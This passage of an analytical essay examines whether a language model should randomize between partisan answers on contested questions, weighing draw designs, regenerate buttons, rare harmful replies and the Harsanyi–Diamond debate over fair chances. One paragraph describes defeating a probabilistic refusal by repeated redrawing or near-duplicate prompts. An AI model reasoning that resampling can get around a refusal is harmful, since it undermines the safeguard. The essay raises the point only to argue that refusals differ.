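| One draw per user | 4.91 | 4.91 | 0 |
| One draw per reply | 4.91 | 4.99 | 3.3 |
| One public text per question | 0 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Always C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With one draw per user, each member of group A gets 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5. The average of 1,000 independent draws has a standard deviation of 5/√1000, or about 0.16, so both groups' averages end up very close to 5, and the expected value of the lower one is 4.91. For n users in each group, this expected value is 5(1 − b), where b is the probability of getting exactly n heads in 2n tosses of a fair coin. It is 2.5 with one user in each group and first exceeds 4, the value of the compromise, with eight users in each group.

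So the lottery can beat the compromise even ex post. The earlier argument that some deterministic policy is always best ex post assumed that both groups receive the same response, and it fails when they receive separate ones. (If the operator knew each user's group, it could simply give P to A and Q to B. The example concerns a model that can't tell, or that its developers don't want to adapt to what it guesses about a user's politics.)

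The designs rank differently in the last column. After 100 separate draws per user, the unluckiest of the 2,000 users averages about 3.3, which is worse than the compromise. With public texts, everyone in a group has the same luck, and the unluckier group ends only about 0.4 below 5. Many shared draws therefore protect the worst-off individual better than separate draws do, though separate draws better protect the group average.

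### Inequality between groups and within them

Independent draws move the inequality that a shared coin creates from between groups to within them. Under either design, the reward of a user in group A on a single question has a variance of 25, which is the sum of the variance of the group's average and the expected variance among its members. With a shared coin, these are 25 and 0, since all the members win or lose together. With one draw per user, they are 0.025 and 24.975. A developer who reports only group averages would see almost perfect equality between the groups in the second case, although about half of each group got nothing.

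Bovens discusses this choice using an example from food safety. Three people face three equally likely states of the world, and each has a utility of 1 if they stay healthy and 0 if they die. Under "correlated risk," all three die in one state and nobody dies in the other two. Under "anti-correlated risk," exactly one person dies in each state, a different person each time. Each person's expected utility is 2/3 in both cases. A policy analyst who dislikes unequal outcomes prefers correlated risk, and one who wants to avoid a catastrophe prefers anti-correlated risk.

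His formula for aversion to a spread of values squares the average of their square roots. It gives correlated risk a score of 2/3 and anti-correlated risk 4/9 when applied to the people within each state, and the reverse when applied to the average utilities of the states. Bovens thinks the right concern depends on what is at stake. Catastrophe matters more when people may die, and inequality perhaps matters more when they may lose money.

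In his third case, "focused risk," the same person dies in every state, much as group B always loses when a model always answers P. An analyst who cares only about unequal expectations ranks focused risk last and the other two cases equal. Maximin over expected rewards likewise penalizes always answering P but gives the same score to a shared coin and separate ones.

The case against using one draw for everyone is strongest when the answers users receive combine to affect a collective result. A model that gives every voter the same partisan answer before a referendum could shift the vote. Independent draws would push voters in opposite directions, and the effects would mostly cancel out.

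### The number of independent draws

The standard deviation of a group's average is 5/√k, where k is the number of independent draws that contribute equally to the average. The number of users affects this standard deviation only if each user has a separate draw. If the operator sorts 1,000 users into 10 clusters of 100 and tosses one coin per cluster, the standard deviation is 1.58, compared with 0.16 with one coin per user.

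A system can have fewer independent draws than its designers intended. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examines a chatbot that stored some of its answers and replayed them word for word to later visitors. If 1,000 users ask the same question and all receive one stored answer, the group has had one draw, as if everyone had read the same public text. Conversations also reduce the number of independent draws, because each reply depends on the text so far. If the first reply in each conversation determines the position taken in the rest, a user who receives 100 replies in five conversations has had only five draws, and the standard deviation of that user's average is 2.2 instead of 0.5.

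Researchers who replace random classifiers with fixed ones face the same trade-off. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* compares hashing with picking one random approval threshold for everyone. If everyone's score is ½, the single threshold approves either everybody or nobody, like the shared coin. Hashing approves about half, but it often gives similar people different decisions. The paper's own method is a compromise that usually gives similar people the same threshold. Cotter and colleagues propose hashing clusters of similar cases, and their error bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of clusters when the clusters are about the same size.

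Choosing a mixture by its expected score doesn't determine how often to draw from it. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts weights on 55 system prompts, the instructions that an operator places before a user's message. It chooses the weights to minimize the worst expected loss over 72 combinations of a quality measure and a way of phrasing the question, while keeping the average loss low. The expected losses are the same whether the operator then draws one prompt for everybody, one per user or one per reply.

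The outcomes users receive depend on how often the operator draws a prompt. In nine of ten combinations of model and subject, the mixture had a lower worst-case loss on the development data than any single prompt. In those nine cases, an operator who drew one prompt for everyone would therefore have a higher worst-case loss than the mixture, whichever prompt came up. If the operator drew a prompt for each reply, the worst-off group's average loss would come close to the mixture's worst-case loss.

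Coordinating draws can also remove some of the luck without changing anyone's chances. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (Chen and Long, 2026) studies goods that arrive one at a time and must go to one of n people immediately. Giving all the goods to one randomly chosen person is exactly fair ex ante, but every possible outcome can be very unfair. Any rule that gives each person a 1/n chance of each good has the same expected values, whether or not the draws are independent.

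Chen and Long score each realized allocation by how close its worst-served person comes to a proportional share after adding one good that the person didn't get. They then average the scores over draws. With independent draws, the guaranteed score falls toward 0 as n grows, roughly as 1/log n. Their rule keeps it at about 0.38 or above for large n by having each person accept exactly one of every k goods of similar value that reach them.

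An operator could do something similar by fixing the number of copies of each response and randomizing only their order. If group A's 1,000 users receive 500 copies of P and 500 of Q, the group's average is exactly 5. If each user asks 100 questions and receives 50 copies of each response, every user averages exactly 5, which is better than the compromise. The operator has to know who belongs to group A for the first scheme and keep a record of each user's replies for the second. Neither scheme helps a user who asks only one question.

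### Averaging over one user's replies

A user who asks 100 questions and gets a fresh draw each time can expect an average of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 1.8% of such users average less than the 4 the compromise would have given them. The share is 17% for users who ask ten questions and 50% for those who ask one.

The value of this averaging depends on how a user's welfare relates to the rewards of separate replies. Suppose welfare is the square root of the user's average reward, so that a low average hurts more than a high one helps. Always answering C then gives a user a welfare of 2. One fixed draw per user gives an expected welfare of ½√10, about 1.58. A fresh draw for each reply gives about 1.91 after two questions, 2.05 after three and 2.23 after 100. The lottery can therefore be worse than the compromise for a user who asks one or two questions but better for a user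 who asks more.

This calculation assumes that a good reply makes up for a bad one. That is reasonable when one person asks many questions of similar importance, such as which film to watch each week. It isn't reasonable when the person acts on the first reply, when one question matters far more than the others, or when the person asks only once. In *Worth the Wait?*, the baseline chance that a visitor asked a second question was 8.8%, and replaying a stored first answer did not detectably change it. The prompts in that comparison were short and often assigned, so ordinary users may well ask more, but some will still see a single reply.

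People who see only one reply also find it hard to recognize that it came from a lottery. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. These researchers judged prompts by looking at many outputs because one output can mislead. Before she could send prompts automatically, one of them recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times, which few users would do. The paper cites evidence that people over-generalize from a single result when revising prompts, so a user who gets P may take it to be the model's settled answer.

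The interviewees wanted variety in creative writing and consistency on facts, though not identical wording. This suggests another limit on averaging, because a user who asks the same factual question twice and gets opposite answers has received one wrong answer, which the right one does not offset.

### Grave replies

Some replies do harm that no number of good ones can undo, such as advice that persuades someone not to seek urgent treatment. For these, the relevant quantity is the probability that a user ever receives one. If a reply has a 1% chance of appearing each time, a user has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of receiving it at least once in 100 independent replies, and a 95% chance in 300.

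Drawing per user rather than per reply can change that number greatly, even at the same average rate. Suppose that an operator instead assigns 1% of users to a model that always gives the grave reply and 99% to one that never does. The average is still one grave reply per 100, but 1% of users now receive all of them. If the first exposure does all the harm, a fresh draw for each reply harms about 63 times as many people. If a reply does harm only through repetition, as a slanted claim might, a fixed assignment could be worse because it gives the same few users 100 grave replies each.

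Such replies barely change the expected reward. If a reply lowers a user's reward by 100 points and has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, it lowers the expected reward by 0.0001, too little to affect a comparison between P, Q and C. It will be absent from a test of 10,000 replies about 99% of the time, but it will appear about 1,000 times in a billion replies.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's "elicitation probability," the chance that the query produces a given behavior. They found that the largest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, and they could forecast undesirable behaviors across up to three orders of magnitude of query volume. Direct evaluation is too imprecise when severe behaviors are rare, so *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes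 a way to estimate their probability without access to a model's internals. A developer who adopts a lottery for fairness would need such estimates for every response in the mixture, since a response that the lottery uses half the time reaches many more users than one that ordinary training has nearly eliminated.

### Redrawing and fixed assignment

Many chatbots let users request a new reply with a "regenerate" button. In the example, a user in group A who redraws until P appears needs two draws on average, counting the first, and has a 97% chance of seeing P within five. If everyone redrew until they got their preferred answer, they would in effect be choosing it, and both groups would get close to 10, more than any policy can give both of them with a single draw.

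However, one group may use the button more than the other. If every A user who gets Q redraws once and no B user redraws, A's expected reward rises to 7.5 while B's stays at 5. To make them equal, the operator would have to lower the probability of P to about 38%, giving each group an expected reward of about 6.18. A policy that developers balanced for single replies can thus favor whichever group redraws more often.

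People who want a forbidden output can redraw too. Cotter and colleagues describe a random spam filter that rejects each message with 99% probability, which a spammer can defeat by sending hundreds of copies. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time can be defeated the same way. Hashing the message gives exact copies the same result, but as they point out, the spammer can still send variants that differ only in spacing. Even if a lottery over answers to contested questions is defensible, the argument for it doesn't apply to refusals.

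A redraw need not come from the same distribution as the first draw. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) reports the results of giving ChatGPT a 26-question test 60 times, with a new conversation for each question. The researchers avoided the regenerate option because the new reply tended to be different from the first by design. If a redraw always gave the other response, every user in the example could get their favorite within two tries.

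In *The Programmer's Assistant* (2023), a coding chatbot had a "try again" button that removed the last reply from the model's context and sampled at a higher temperature. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal. If two replies differ in a single token and have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, the probabilities become 75% and 25% at temperature 2, so the button would produce the rarer reply two and a half times as often. Current products may work differently, but anyone who measures a policy by pressing such a button could be measuring a different policy from the one that produced the first reply.

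Under fixed assignment, pressing the button no longer changes which side a user gets, and users don't get contradictory answers. Companies that run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different users, commonly fix assignments by hashing each user's identifier so that the same person always sees the same version. In the example, though, half of each group gets an answer worth 0 to them every time they ask.

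An operator can soften this by hashing the identifier together with the question. The same user asking the same question would then always get the same side, but different questions would have separate draws, so a user's average over 100 questions would again have a standard deviation of 0.5. A user could still get a new draw by rewording the question or opening a second account. Alternatively, to keep each user's treatment consistent for a while without making it permanent, the operator could fix the assignment for a month and then draw again. This gives a user 12 draws a year and an average with a standard deviation of about 1.4, though it doesn't settle whether an operator may assign users by lot at all.

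## The Harsanyi–Diamond dispute over fair chances

However an operator runs the lottery between P and Q, about half the users get an answer worth nothing to them on any one question. Maximin over expected rewards treats the chance they had of a useful answer as a point in the lottery's favor. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem implying that such a chance has no value beyond what it adds to an expected total. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example about two people and one good. They disagreed about whether an axiom of rational choice applies to a society as it does to a person.

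### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi started from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice among lotteries. If a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, called its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The axiom that matters most here is independence. Under this axiom, a preference or indifference between two options does not change when we mix each of them, with the same probability, with the same third option. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, borrowed his axioms from the economist Jacob Marschak and considered the one about mixing indifferent options decisive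 for obtaining a utility scale instead of only a ranking.

The theorem, as Mongin and Pivato state it, has three premises:

- Every individual's preferences among lotteries obey expected utility theory.
- Society's preferences among lotteries obey it too.
- Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

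The unanimity premise is a form of ex ante Pareto, the principle that a lottery is better if it gives everyone a higher expected utility or, in the case of groups, a higher expected reward. From the three premises it follows that society's utility W for any lottery p is a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p):

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where the weights a₁, …, aₙ are positive and b is a constant.

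The proof begins with two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities. Everyone is indifferent between them, so by unanimity they must have the same social value. Society's value for a lottery therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Under expected utility theory, the value of a mixture of two lotteries is the probability-weighted average of their values, both for each person and for society. The function from individual utilities to social value must preserve these averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does so. The second half of the unanimity premise makes it possible to choose positive weights, since society must prefer a change that benefits one person and leaves nobody else worse off. Harsanyi's original premises covered only indifference, and he added in a note that ruling out negative weights takes one more postulate.

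In the example with P, Q and C, a society that accepts all three premises must rank at least one partisan answer, P or Q, above the compromise C, whatever weights it uses. If we treat the two groups as the individuals and their rewards as utilities, both groups expect 5 from the even mixture of P and Q and 4 from C, so by unanimity society prefers the mixture. Society's value for the mixture is the average of its values for P and Q, so it must value at least one of them more than C.

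Harsanyi called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial," but they don't imply equal weights, which require a further premise that treats people alike. The assumptions also presuppose that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that, except in special cases, the assumptions become inconsistent when two people with different utilities also assign different probabilities to the same events. A developer can avoid this difficulty by using the model's own probabilities for every group. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pursued a separate dispute over whether the sum of utilities measures welfare at all.

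### Diamond's example

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's article, supposes that two people, A and B, both want a good that only one of them can have. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1, and the other has 0. The argument runs as follows:

1. Society is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), since nothing relevant distinguishes A from B.
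2. By independence, it remains indifferent if we mix each of these, at even odds, with (1, 0). Mixing (1, 0) with itself gives (1, 0) for certain. Mixing (0, 1) with (1, 0) gives a coin toss between the two.
3. So society is indifferent between giving the good to A outright and tossing a coin for it.
4. But the coin toss is strictly better, because it gives B what Diamond calls a "fair shake."

The third claim follows from the first two, so anyone who accepts the fourth must reject the first or the second. Rejecting the first would mean favoring A or B for no reason, so Diamond rejects independence for society, though he can keep it for individuals. Adopting a weaker axiom instead doesn't help Harsanyi's critics much. The coin yields either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a society that judges a lottery only by how good each possible result is will still rank the toss no higher than the gift.

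In 1958 and 1961, the economist Robert Strotz had already published cases similar to Diamond's example. Sen observed that Diamond's intuition requires us to know that the person left with 0 is worse off than the person with 1, whereas adding up welfare requires only that we can compare one person's gain with another's loss. In the language model case, P and Q correspond to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the equal-weighted sum is 10 for both and for every mixture of them.

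The intuition behind Diamond's fourth claim has a long history in law and public life. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, because a lot puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and because it guards against partiality. Harsanyi could accept the second reason without giving chances any value, because it concerns only the decision maker's bias. A developer choosing between two tied partisan answers might toss a coin for the same reason, to keep the company's politics out of the choice.

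### Harsanyi's defense of independence

In 1975 Harsanyi replied that social decisions are not exempt from the standards of rationality that apply to individuals. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, went further and argued that policy makers cannot escape these standards. Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example tests whether independence should be one of those standards. Mongin and Pivato endorse Sen's answer.

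A better argument for the axiom than its general acceptance is that when a coin lands heads, the result on tails never happens, so it seems that it shouldn't affect how good the result on heads is. Epstein and Segal give the example of a person who is indifferent between a bottle of wine and a steak. This person may well prefer a meal with some of each, because the two go together, but a coin toss between them never delivers both. The argument is persuasive for one person choosing among private pleasures. In Diamond's example, however, B's complaint is that B never had a chance of the good, which is still true when A has it. The complaint may or may not be sound, but pointing out that only one result happens doesn't answer it.

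Harsanyi instead advised people who found the sum insufficiently egalitarian to give up the unanimity premise and keep the rationality axioms, as an ex post rule does. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that he called the premise the "individualism postulate," which suggests he thought giving it up would be a serious loss.

Harsanyi's second reply was that even if fair chances have value, nature has already supplied them. He asked why an official's lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature." Before anyone knows who will be born as A and who as B, a rule of always giving the good to A offers each person an equal chance of it. One of his examples is a policy of randomly redistributing people's genes through genetic engineering. Few of us would think this an improvement on the genes people were born with, even though it would give everyone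 a new chance.

Epstein and Segal reply that the redistribution doesn't follow from their view. Society should randomize between two options only while it is indifferent between them, and after one draw of genes people may no longer have equal claims to the best ones. They argue that the example counts against Harsanyi, because the sum of utilities is the same whether genes are reshuffled or left alone. They add that if transplants were free and safe and somebody's organ failed, the sum would also be the same whether society left that person with the loss or forced a randomly chosen healthy person to swap organs.

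Harsanyi's reply leaves open when birth counts as a fair lottery. If society must send one of two people to war, and the rule is to send whoever has green eyes, Epstein and Segal say that whether birth already served as the lottery depends on whether society is still indifferent between the two people. Their theory doesn't settle that. If birth always counted, a rule that favored the children of nobles would be fair, because everybody would have had an equal chance before birth. Similarly, a model that always answered P would be fair to both groups, because any user might have been born into group A. Simon Grant and colleagues, whose work Mongin and Pivato discuss, separate lotteries over who a person turns out to be from lotteries over what happens to people, and they do not require an impartial observer to treat the two as interchangeable. If the observer prefers lotteries over what happens,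 welfare becomes a sum of concave functions of people's expected utilities, such as the sum of their square roots.

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, argues against the coin without appealing to birth. Suppose a device carries the winner's name, either Ann or Bob. If we read it and find Ann's name, using the device amounts to giving her the good outright. If we find Bob's name, an impartial evaluator should think the result equally good. If nobody can read the name, the evaluator's judgment should stay the same, because it would have been the same whichever name was there. The way a coin leaves the hand determines how it lands, so a coin is such a device, and the toss only makes it seem that both people can win.

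The argument applies almost literally to a language model, which usually samples with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that computes its numbers from a starting value called the seed. Apart from randomness in the computing system, the seed and the prompt fix the reply before the model starts writing. A defender of lotteries therefore shouldn't say that the draw is fair because the future is open. A more plausible reason is that the seed has nothing to do with the user's group.

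Fleurbaey accepts something close to this. He grants that giving the good to Ann looks worse than a coin toss if she was chosen for being the niece of the king's butler, but suggests that the two are plausibly equivalent if an earlier toss selected her. On that view, a policy of always answering P is fair if an impartial draw picked P over Q, and unfair if the developer picked it out of sympathy. We can't tell which happened from the policy alone, because it gives P probability 1 in both cases.

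### Broome's proposal to count unfairness as an outcome

The philosopher John Broome tried to keep both independence and the judgment that the coin is better. If B loses without having had a chance, B suffers an unfairness as well as the loss, and the description of the outcome should include it. Suppose the unfairness lowers B's welfare by 0.3. Giving the good to A outright then produces (1, −0.3), with a total of 0.7, while the coin toss produces (1, 0) or (0, 1), with a total of 1 either way. The coin toss has the higher total, so society can prefer it without violating any axiom. Diamond's second step fails because it treats "A gets the good outright" and "A wins the toss" as the same outcome.

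The usual objection to this proposal is that it leaves the independence axiom without content. Fleurbaey writes that independence then "loses its bite." Someone whose choices among gambles followed no pattern could always say that winning one gamble is a different outcome from winning another. Broome's answer was to distinguish two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. This restores some content, but we then have to decide whether a lost chance is a good reason for a preference before we can apply independence to Diamond's example. If it is, Diamond was right about the coin, and if it isn't, Harsanyi was, so that decision settles the dispute without help from the axiom.

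The proposal to include facts about chances in the outcomes also weakens the theorem it was meant to protect. Harsanyi's proof compares lotteries over all the outcomes, including lotteries that give one outcome for certain. But no lottery can give "B loses after having had an even chance" for certain, because then B would not have had a chance. Some of the lotteries that the proof uses therefore no longer make sense, and the weighted sum needs a different derivation.

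A developer who followed Broome would need more than a reward for each response to train a model. The text of P is the same whether a policy gives it half the time or always, so a reward model that scores only the text can't penalize the unfairness. The developer could maximize the sum of expected rewards minus a constant times the gap between the probabilities of P and Q. The even mixture then scores 10, and always answering P scores 10 minus the constant. Broome could describe this objective as a sum of utilities that include fairness. But the penalty isn't linear in the policy's probabilities, so the training objective departs from Harsanyi's sum just as Diamond's view does.

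Broome also explained why a lottery is fair. He held that people can have claims to a good, which are stronger than reasons for giving it to them, and that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims therefore call for equal satisfaction. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his remark that fairness is perfect if all the candidates get the same quantity, even "none at all." When there is one kidney and two patients with equal claims, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but would waste the kidney. A lottery avoids the waste and gives each patient an equal chance, which Broome counted as partial satisfaction of the claim. It is less fair than equal shares, but fairer than simply giving the kidney to one patient. If one patient's claim is stronger, that patient should have a proportionally greater chance.

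In the example, this account doesn't favor the lottery over the compromise on grounds of fairness. C gives both groups 4, which is perfectly fair, as a useless reply worth 0 to each would be. The lottery has a higher expected total, 10 against 8, which a developer has to weigh against some loss of fairness. On a stricter view than Broome's, chances matter only between options that are equally fair in their results, so C is better than the lottery even if it is worth only 1 to each group. Either way, the case for the coin is clearest when no acceptable compromise exists. The account also assumes that each group has a claim to its favorite answer, which is far from obvious for a contested question.

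### A mother who tosses once

Diamond's view faces a practical objection, which Fleurbaey traces to Peter Hammond. Suppose the coin lands for A. Society can now give the good to A or toss again. If tossing was better before, it seems better now too, so society will keep tossing and never hand over the good.

Mark Machina answered with a story about a mother who has one present and two children. She prefers to draw at random and give the present to the winner. The loser may ask for another draw, but he has already had his chance. The mother's preference is consistent if she judges each choice together with the history that led to it. In Epstein and Segal's precise version of this idea, society should compare its options after the first draw by combining each one with the result that the draw could have produced but didn't.

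Under maximin over expected rewards, for example, each group has an overall expected reward of 5 if the operator accepts the result when the toss comes up P. Tossing again whenever P comes up would give A an overall expected reward of 2.5 and B 7.5. The operator has no reason to toss again, because that would make the procedure less fair.

Epstein and Segal also show what happens if society ignores the first toss. Two people compete for an indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and society has two units of money to divide between them. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. Welfare is the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7 and welfare is 49. If person 1 wins and society then recalculates the product without considering the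 toss, it will break the plan and give all the money to person 2, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. If it also counts the result that didn't occur, in which person 1 would have had 2 and person 2 would have had 12, keeping the plan is worth 49 and breaking it is worth 45.

So the objection about endless tossing fails, but the rule that answers it gives less weight, after the toss, to whoever would have done better under the result that didn't occur. In the example that is person 2, who has just lost. An egalitarian might instead think that the loser of a fair draw deserves some extra consideration when society hands out the next good. The rule also needs a starting date for the history it counts, and Epstein and Segal don't supply one.

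A chatbot with a "regenerate" button is like a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, then agrees to toss it again when the loser asks. A model that starts afresh each time has no record that the user has already had a fair chance. Fixed assignment holds each user to the result of the first draw.

### Epstein and Segal's quadratic welfare

Epstein and Segal wanted to know what a social welfare function looks like if it keeps as much of Harsanyi's theorem as possible while agreeing with Diamond. They keep expected utility for individuals and a strong form of ex ante Pareto, add a continuity condition, and replace independence for society with two axioms:

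- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between two lotteries, a mixture with chances of 1/3 and 2/3 is exactly as good as one with chances of 2/3 and 1/3, and likewise for any other proportions.
- Randomization preference: if society is indifferent between two lotteries but some people prefer the first and others the second, an even mixture of the two is strictly better than either.

Independence implies mixture symmetry and contradicts randomization preference. Epstein and Segal prove that society satisfies all their axioms exactly when its welfare function is quadratic, strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave in people's expected utilities. Strict quasi-concavity means that the midpoint between two equally good lists of expected utilities is better than either list.

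For two people treated alike, with utilities on a common scale with a meaningful zero, one family of such functions is

W = λ(u_A² + u_B²) + 2u_A u_B, with λ at least 0 and below 1.

At λ = 1 this would become the square of the sum, which ranks options the same way the sum does. A smaller λ penalizes inequality between the two expectations more. With λ = 0.5, the even mixture of P and Q scores 75, always answering P scores 50, and the compromise scores 48. With λ = 0.2, the scores are 60, 20 and 38.4. The mixture scores highest in both cases, and λ determines whether the compromise scores above or below a model that always takes one side.

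The axioms also imply that when society is indifferent between two options about which people disagree, an even mixture is better than any other mixture of the two. Epstein and Segal take this to capture the idea of a fair coin. Their proof relies heavily on mixture symmetry, which they defend by saying that a society that judges two sides' claims to be balanced would contradict itself if it then cared which side got the better odds.

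### Tied answers in training

The two views differ on what a developer should do when answers tie. Under the equal-weighted sum, any way of choosing between P and Q is optimal, including always answering P, while Diamond's view requires flipping the coin. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to an AI that aggregates people's preferences. Any way of breaking ties would likewise be optimal for such a system.

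The KL penalty can hide this difference, because it keeps some variety in the answers under either objective. Suppose the starting model gives P nine times the probability of Q. P and Q have equal weighted rewards, so training on the sum leaves the ratio at nine to one, however weak the penalty. If the compromise has negligible probability, group A's expected reward is about 9 and group B's is about 1.

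At τ = 1, maximin with the same penalty shifts the weights to about 0.39 on A and 0.61 on B, which makes P and Q equally probable again.

The dispute matters most when one draw covers everyone, as with a public text. With separate draws for many users, the two groups' averages come out nearly equal, so someone who cares only about those averages will prefer the lottery to always answering P, even if they place no value on a lost chance. With a single public answer, one group gets 10 and the other gets 0 however the operator chose it, so the same person would have to value the chance itself to prefer the lottery.

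### From fair chances to maximin

Diamond's example supports using a rule that values chances, but many rules fit that description. Epstein and Segal note that a concern for fair chances fits any welfare function that is strictly quasi-concave in people's expected utilities. Suppose P still gives A 10 and B 0, but Q now gives A 0 and B only 5, and no compromise is available. The table shows the best policy under five rules.

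| Rule applied to expected rewards | Probability of P | Expected reward, A | Expected reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 2/3 | 6.67 | 1.67 |
| Quadratic, λ = 0.2 | 0.6 | 6 | 2 |
| Product (quadratic, λ = 0) | 1/2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Maximin | 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Like Diamond, all the rules except the sum rank a coin toss above an outright gift when each person has 1 at stake. They give different results when the stakes are unequal. Diamond's phrase "a fair shake" suggests equal chances, and only the product gives P and Q equal chances here. Maximin equalizes expected rewards, so B gets its favorite answer twice as often as A does. Equal chances and equal expectations coincide in Diamond's own example, so we can't use it to determine which of them fairness requires.

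Maximin violates mixture symmetry. It ranks always answering P and always answering Q equally, since each leaves some group with 0. By mixture symmetry, a policy that answers P with probability 1/3 and Q otherwise must then be as good as one that answers P with probability 2/3 and Q otherwise. But maximin values the first policy at 3.33 and the second at 1.67.

One could still read Diamond's fairness as a step toward maximin. Nzitat (2001), in *From equality to inequality*, interprets it as a simple form of the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst off. But Nzitat also finds several conceptions of equal treatment, each with its own welfare function, and no ethical or scientific way to show that one is best. Rawls defended maximin by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be and refused to assign probabilities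 to the possibilities. Even if that argument succeeds, it doesn't settle whether a group's position is its expected reward or the reward it actually gets.

With three groups, maximin over expected rewards can even contradict Diamond. Suppose that P gives the groups 10, 0 and 0, and that Q gives them 0, 10 and 0. The first two groups are like A and B in Diamond's example, and a coin toss would give them an equal chance of getting 10. But the third group always gets 0, so the smallest expected reward is 0 whether the model always answers P or tosses the coin, and maximin is indifferent. Leximin, which breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off groups, prefers the coin.

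## What each rule gives up, and rules that combine them

Diamond's coin toss sacrifices nothing, because one person must go without the prize whatever society does. A lottery between partisan answers is different when a compromise is available, and then any rule that gives enough weight to equality has to give up a plausible principle. This is easiest to see when one draw decides the answer for everyone. Suppose an operator will publish a single text and must choose between the even mixture of P and Q, which gives each group an expected reward of 5, and the compromise C, which gives each group 4.

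### Ex ante Pareto against dominance

Ex post maximin ranks C first. Both groups expect more from the mixture, so this ranking breaks ex ante Pareto. Here each group gives up one point in expectation, but the loss can be much larger, since the rule would still rank C first if C were worth only 0.01 to each group.

Ex ante maximin violates dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if its result is better however the chance event turns out. The mixture always ends in P or Q. Ex ante maximin ranks each of these, when certain, below C because its smallest reward is 0, yet it ranks the mixture first. The rule would give the same rankings even if C were worth 4.99 to each group.

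A more sophisticated rule can't avoid this conflict. If a rule ranks the compromise C above each of the partisan answers P and Q when each is certain, then dominance implies that C is better than the mixture, while ex ante Pareto implies that the mixture is better than C. This argument doesn't use independence, so the conflict remains even for a society that keeps only dominance from Harsanyi's rationality axioms. A rule that satisfies both principles must rank at least one partisan answer at least as high as the compromise, as the equal-weighted sum does.

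Breaking ex ante Pareto sometimes sacrifices little. Mongin and Pivato compare two coin tosses that decide which of two people gets the larger amount. The first toss gives them 9 and 81, and the second gives them 25 and 64. Each person expects 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second. A rule that looks at results can justify the second toss because it raises the loser from 9 to 25 and lowers each person's expectation by only half a point.

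### Deciding as a fully informed adviser would

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, considers violating dominance a serious defect. He describes a change in climate that would either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low latitudes or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than it would be without the change. But each person has a chance of gaining, so nobody's expected welfare need fall. If nobody's does, a rule that looks only at expectations would count the change as harmless.

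He argues for dominance by imagining an adviser who ranks final results as we do and also knows how every chance event will turn out. For a language model, this could be an engineer who has worked out from the sampler's seed which reply will appear. If the reply will be P, an engineer who applies maximin advises switching to C, because 4 is more than 0, and the advice is the same if the reply will be Q. The operator can predict this advice, and so has every reason to follow it now.

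Defenders of fair chances can object that the engineer has left something out, since the losing group had an even chance of winning. Fleurbaey's argument works only if the numbers describe everything that matters about a result, including how it came about, and he assumes that they do. For the mixture to rank above C under both maximin and dominance, having had an even chance must be worth more than 4 points to the losing group, or 40% of the value of its favorite answer.

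Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, drop this assumption and let the value of a result depend on what could have happened instead. Dominance then rules out much less. They still find that if a rule can assess one part of the population separately from the rest, it cannot both give priority to the worst-off and respect individual preferences.

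Fleurbaey also questions whether unanimity before a draw deserves much respect. Both groups prefer the mixture only while neither knows the draw. If they knew that P was coming, A would prefer it to C and B would not. He notes that welfare economists usually put informed preferences ahead of uninformed ones. The evaluator already knows everything relevant, because one group will have 10 and the other 0, and an impartial evaluator does not care which. Fleurbaey and colleagues add that choosing the compromise is in the interest of the future losers, who are bound to exist but don't yet know who they are.

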